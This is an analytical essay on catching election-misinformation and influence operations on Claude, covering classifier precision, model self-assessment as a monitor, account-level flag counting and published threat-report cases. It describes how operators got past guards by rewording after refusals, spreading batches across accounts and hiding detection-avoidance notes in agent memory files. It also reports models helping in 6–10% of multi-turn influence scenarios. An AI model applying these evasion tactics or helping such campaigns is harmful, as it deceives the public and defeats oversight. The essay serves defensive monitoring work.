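A classifier that triggers a warning barely needs to be accurate, because an unnecessary warning does little harm. When people ask Claude about voter registration, polling places or election dates, Anthropic shows a banner that links to a trusted source, which for the US midterms was the nonpartisan service TurboVote. The banner doesn't imply that the user did anything wrong. A classifier that reacts only to topic words is good enough for this, though it would be a poor basis for blocking anyone.

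A careful answer can also make up for a guard's outdated knowledge. In tests that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of more than 600 questions about the midterms, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. For (c), the main model could write the article and add a list of its errors. A teacher would probably welcome the list, though someone who wanted to publish the article could delete it.

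A flag can also trigger a second, better classifier, as in Minko and colleagues' two-stage design. Anthropic, which built a similar system, points out that the first classifier can then raise more false flags without annoying users, because flagged prompts are checked more closely instead of refused.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Anthropic's figure of 0.002% for conversations that broke its election rules came from an analysis of 250,000 conversations over one week, published in October 2026. If the percentage refers to the whole sample, it is about five conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%.

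At a rate of 0.002%, 100,000 conversations would contain two violations. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the rates that Anthropic reports for a method described below. It would correctly flag about 1.6 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000, so about one flag in 640 would be right. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 33 hours to find one or two violations.

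Half the flags are right when the numbers of true and false flags are equal. If p is the share of conversations that violate the policy, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, that happens when

f × (1 − p) = r × p

f = 0.78 × 0.00002 / 0.99998 ≈ 0.0000156

The classifier could therefore wrongly flag only about 0.0016% of harmless conversations, or one in 64,000. Even raising recall to 100% would hardly help, since it would add less than half a true flag per 100,000 conversations.

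| False-positive rate | False flags per 100,000 conversations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 13% |
| 0.0016% | 1.6 | About half |

These inputs come from different measurements, so the result is an illustration and not an estimate of Anthropic's precision. The 0.002% figure is for election rules, while the other two rates are for harmful conversations of every kind. Many of the 1,000 false flags would be about subjects such as hacking, and someone looking for election violations could ignore them.

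The classifier's election flags would be right more often if only conversations about elections or voting could draw false ones. In the October analysis, Anthropic found that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics or social issues and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. If 1% of those election conversations drew a false flag, 100,000 conversations would produce about five false flags, and nearly a quarter of all election flags would be right. The real result would probably be worse, because guards make more mistakes on sensitive subjects than on recipes or spreadsheets.

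Precision would also fall as an election approached. Anthropic found that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. At the same 1% rate, false election flags would rise from five to 50 per 100,000 conversations. If violations had not become more common, only about 3% of the flags would be correct. Many of the extra conversations would come from voters looking for help, especially with judicial races and ballot measures, where people were more likely to ask Claude to help them decide.

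A second classifier would reduce the number of false flags, but getting half of the final flags right would be hard. In the first calculation, it would have to reject all but one or two of the 1,000 conversations that the first classifier had wrongly flagged. Some of these would be satire or teaching material, which both classifiers could easily flag by mistake.

### Asking the model to assess its own conversation

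The 78% and 1% figures come from *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After Claude answers a user, Anthropic's software adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

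Self-assessment takes little extra computation because the software keeps the intermediate results from the conversation in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and generate a few more tokens. A separate guard model of the same size would have to process the whole conversation again. But self-assessment runs after the answer, so it can't stop the first harmful answer. It is more useful for review and for an account's record.

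Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier, a model working from written instructions, had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. These figures measure agreement with another model, not with human judgement. Suppose that the stronger classifier finds 80 of 100 real violations and self-assessment finds 78% of those, or about 62. Its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how many of the other 20 it finds. (The 80 is an invented number.)

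The 1% false-positive rate has the same weakness, because a flag counts as false whenever the stronger classifier disagrees. Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so some of the flags counted as false may have been correct. None of the published rates is specific to misinformation or influence operations.

Self-assessment, in which a model judges a conversation it has just taken part in, also has a problem. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a jailbreak that persuaded Claude to help could also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small separate guard understands less, but the jailbreak has not already worked on it. O'Shei expects developers to pair self-checks with fixed controls that the model cannot override, and Anthropic does use self-assessment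 as one of several layers.

The objection matters less for many influence operations, because they often don't need a jailbreak. A request to shorten a news story looks acceptable. The bigger problem is that an honest self-assessment of that conversation would also show nothing wrong.

### Anthropic's election tests

In April 2026, Anthropic tested its models with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 599 (99.8%). The test measured whether Claude declined or helped, not the accuracy of the classifiers that monitor its conversations.

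An input guard prevents very little harm by flagging an open request for election misinformation that the main model already declines. It is most useful when the model would otherwise have complied, and a score of almost 100% suggests that this is rare for openly harmful election requests.

The perfect score is weaker evidence about legitimate requests in live traffic. A model that wrongly refused 1% of them would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier's false-positive rate was below 0.0016%, a developer would need about 190,000 harmless conversations with no false flags.

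Both models did worse when the harm developed over several messages. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, which followed the step-by-step tactics of influence operations, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. A separate classifier is more useful here, because the models responded inappropriately in 6% to 10% of cases. Anthropic points out that the deployed models have extra monitoring and a system prompt, which should lower that rate.

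Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. In a campaign like that, a guard might have only one human prompt to check.

### What the operators typed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, so they are not a representative sample. They still show which requests might have looked harmful on their own and which needed context.

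| Operation | Work that could look ordinary | Stronger evidence of deception |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Rewriting news stories to a fixed length and format | The same story rewritten with opposite political slants |
| Russian state media | Translations, captions and headlines | Fabricated claims about Moldova's president |
| Russian-run radio output in the Central African Republic | Scripts and job descriptions | Forged government documents |
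| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Dashboards and census analysis | A request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account |
| Kenyan political posts | Polishing drafts and adding hashtags | Instructions to make the posts look spontaneous |
| Campaign for officials in the United Arab Emirates | Briefings on politicians and journalists | A file describing a coordinated operation against the Muslim Brotherhood |

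The Kenyan case closely resembles prompt (e). One person asked for batches of exactly 50 posts and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public instead of a coordinated campaign. A guard with a category for manipulation could have flagged that instruction from a single message. But Anthropic began its investigation after a tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic does not say whether a classifier had already flagged any of the prompts.

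The same person used the same template to advertise shops. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) puts its rules on fake accounts and hidden authorship in one section that covers both political and commercial campaigns. A guard that followed the new rules would not have to determine whether a batch of fake comments was political.

The French agency is the best example of an operation that would be hard to detect from single prompts. Its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The prompts specified a data format, a character limit and three or four internal links per article, which an honest publisher might also want. The evidence of deception came from comparing articles and from sources outside Claude. About 70 supposedly independent sites used the same hosting, and on one day they published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

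In other cases, the evidence was in the text that Claude received but not necessarily in the latest message. The operator working for the Emirati officials reused a file of instructions across hundreds of sessions. An Iranian opposition network stored banned words, approved sources and advice on avoiding detection in the memory files of a shared AI agent. A guard that read only a message such as "write today's posts" would miss this evidence, but one that also read the stored files might detect the operation immediately.

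OpenAI's cases show a similar mixture. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that generated posts for invented Americans and Chinese immigrants. They also asked for code to automate logins and for help extracting usernames and formatting spreadsheets. A classifier could not sensibly flag everyone who asks for that kind of technical help. In some of the most revealing requests, the accounts asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described how they avoided detection. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that the company banned, both probably from China.

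Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes another user, associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. This routine editing request revealed more about the scale of the activity than the openly harmful planning request did.

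The posts need not look suspicious either. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a Russian cluster of accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Paganini explains in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) that the campaign relied on a credible-looking organisation with plenty of content, instead of deepfakes or large numbers of bots. A request to write an article for such an institute would resemble one for a real think tank.

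The usefulness of a verdict varies by case. Several operators made at least one request that a good classifier could have flagged, but many of their other requests were ordinary, and investigators needed wider evidence to find out who was behind each operation and how large it was. Operators probably give themselves away less often than the published cases suggest, because careful ones are less likely to appear in a threat report. The Iranian state operators, for example, repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation.

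### Adding up flags across an account

Recording flags lets a developer combine weak evidence from several conversations. Suppose investigators look at an account only after five of its 50 conversations have been flagged. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, only about 15 in 100,000 harmless accounts would reach five flags. If a classifier recognised 20% of an influence operation's conversations, it would have a 98% chance of flagging at least five of the 50.

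If one account in 100,000 ran such an operation, investigators would have about 16 accounts to examine, one of them real. That is still mostly false alarms, but a small team could examine 16 accounts properly. (All these numbers except the 1% are invented.)

The calculation depends on false flags being independent, and they often aren't. A fact-checker pastes in false claims every day, and a satirical writer may ask for fake news every week. If the guard wrongly flagged 20% of their conversations, they would be as likely to reach the threshold as the influence operation. Counting flags therefore works well against random errors, but repeated errors fall mostly on people who work with misinformation. Investigators have to read an account's conversations, or at least a summary of them, before they act.

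*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes one way to look beyond individual messages by building summaries in layers. They developed the method at Anthropic to monitor Claude's use of computers and call the work early research. A summary could connect ten separate requests for the posts in (e), but it may omit the one detail that shows the writer is a novelist.

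Operators can also spread their work across accounts. The person behind a fake-news operation in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and generated at least 1,500 headlines in batches of 15. If they had divided 100 batches evenly among the accounts, each account would have produced three or four, below the threshold of five flags. Anthropic could still look for the repeated format, since every batch also contained three fabricated stories and 15 image prompts.

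Similar content does not prove that accounts belong together. OpenAI's report on a campaign about technology and tariffs describes an X account that had posted both a ChatGPT-generated cartoon and images shared by an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI considered this too little evidence to link the two operations conclusively. Two unrelated users may also paste the same campaign leaflet or use the same public template.

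Anthropic attributes two of its nine discoveries to outside tips, two to internal detections, and five to its own investigations. It does not specify how many of those began with an automatic flag. The two tips show that account records don't reveal some operations to investigators, or at least not soon enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so a single company usually has only part of the evidence.

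### When to block and when to investigate

A prompt guard acts before anyone receives the text, whereas an investigation may take weeks. By the time Anthropic banned the French agency, its network had published thousands of articles. Blocking is also the only useful response to a single harmful request from someone who never returns, because there is no pattern to investigate. That may be reason enough to block a false medical article like (b), even if the request is unconnected to a campaign.

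But operators learn from blocked requests what to change. After Claude refused some requests from the operator of the Malaysian election platform, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the same tools. The operator in the Central African Republic switched to claims from anonymous sources when Claude refused to name real people as militants. Recording such attempts gives investigators evidence that a refusal alone would not.

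A developer might even let borderline requests through while it investigates, at the risk that the text does harm in the meantime. Anthropic rates the spread of influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale. It put the Kenyan posts in the lowest category and the French network in the second. Most of the content it found drew little or no real engagement. The exceptions mainly involved state media that already had audiences, such as the radio station in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic placed in category four. For ordinary fake accounts, then, missing one prompt usually does little harm, and a developer can wait for better evidence before it bans someone.

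Account-level action also has a larger effect when it is right. Anthropic banned the accounts in all nine operations and shared identifying details with other companies in many of them. A ban stops an operation's login code and work reports as well as its posts. But it is much worse for an innocent user than one refused prompt, so it needs much stronger evidence. As a milder step, Anthropic can disable at least one tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

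### Privacy

A prompt guard can score a message without storing it, but an account-level investigation needs a record of earlier conversations and often a person to read them. Those conversations may reveal a user's politics, health or employer. Linking several accounts to one person requires even more information, and the people it could harm most include journalists and dissidents who have good reason to hide their identities.

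Some business customers have avoided this problem through zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations. Without those records, it is hard to find misuse that is spread across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposes storing the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the service entered public beta in November.

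According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers objected to outsiders doing the review, not to review itself. Many hold legal or medical material that only certain employees may read. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic's staff do not review the conversations.

This should work well when a criminal steals a company's login details, because the company wants to find the intruder. It would work less well if the company itself sold influence operations, as the French agency and the Turkish firm behind the Malaysian platform did, because the people reviewing the flags would be colleagues of the people writing the prompts.
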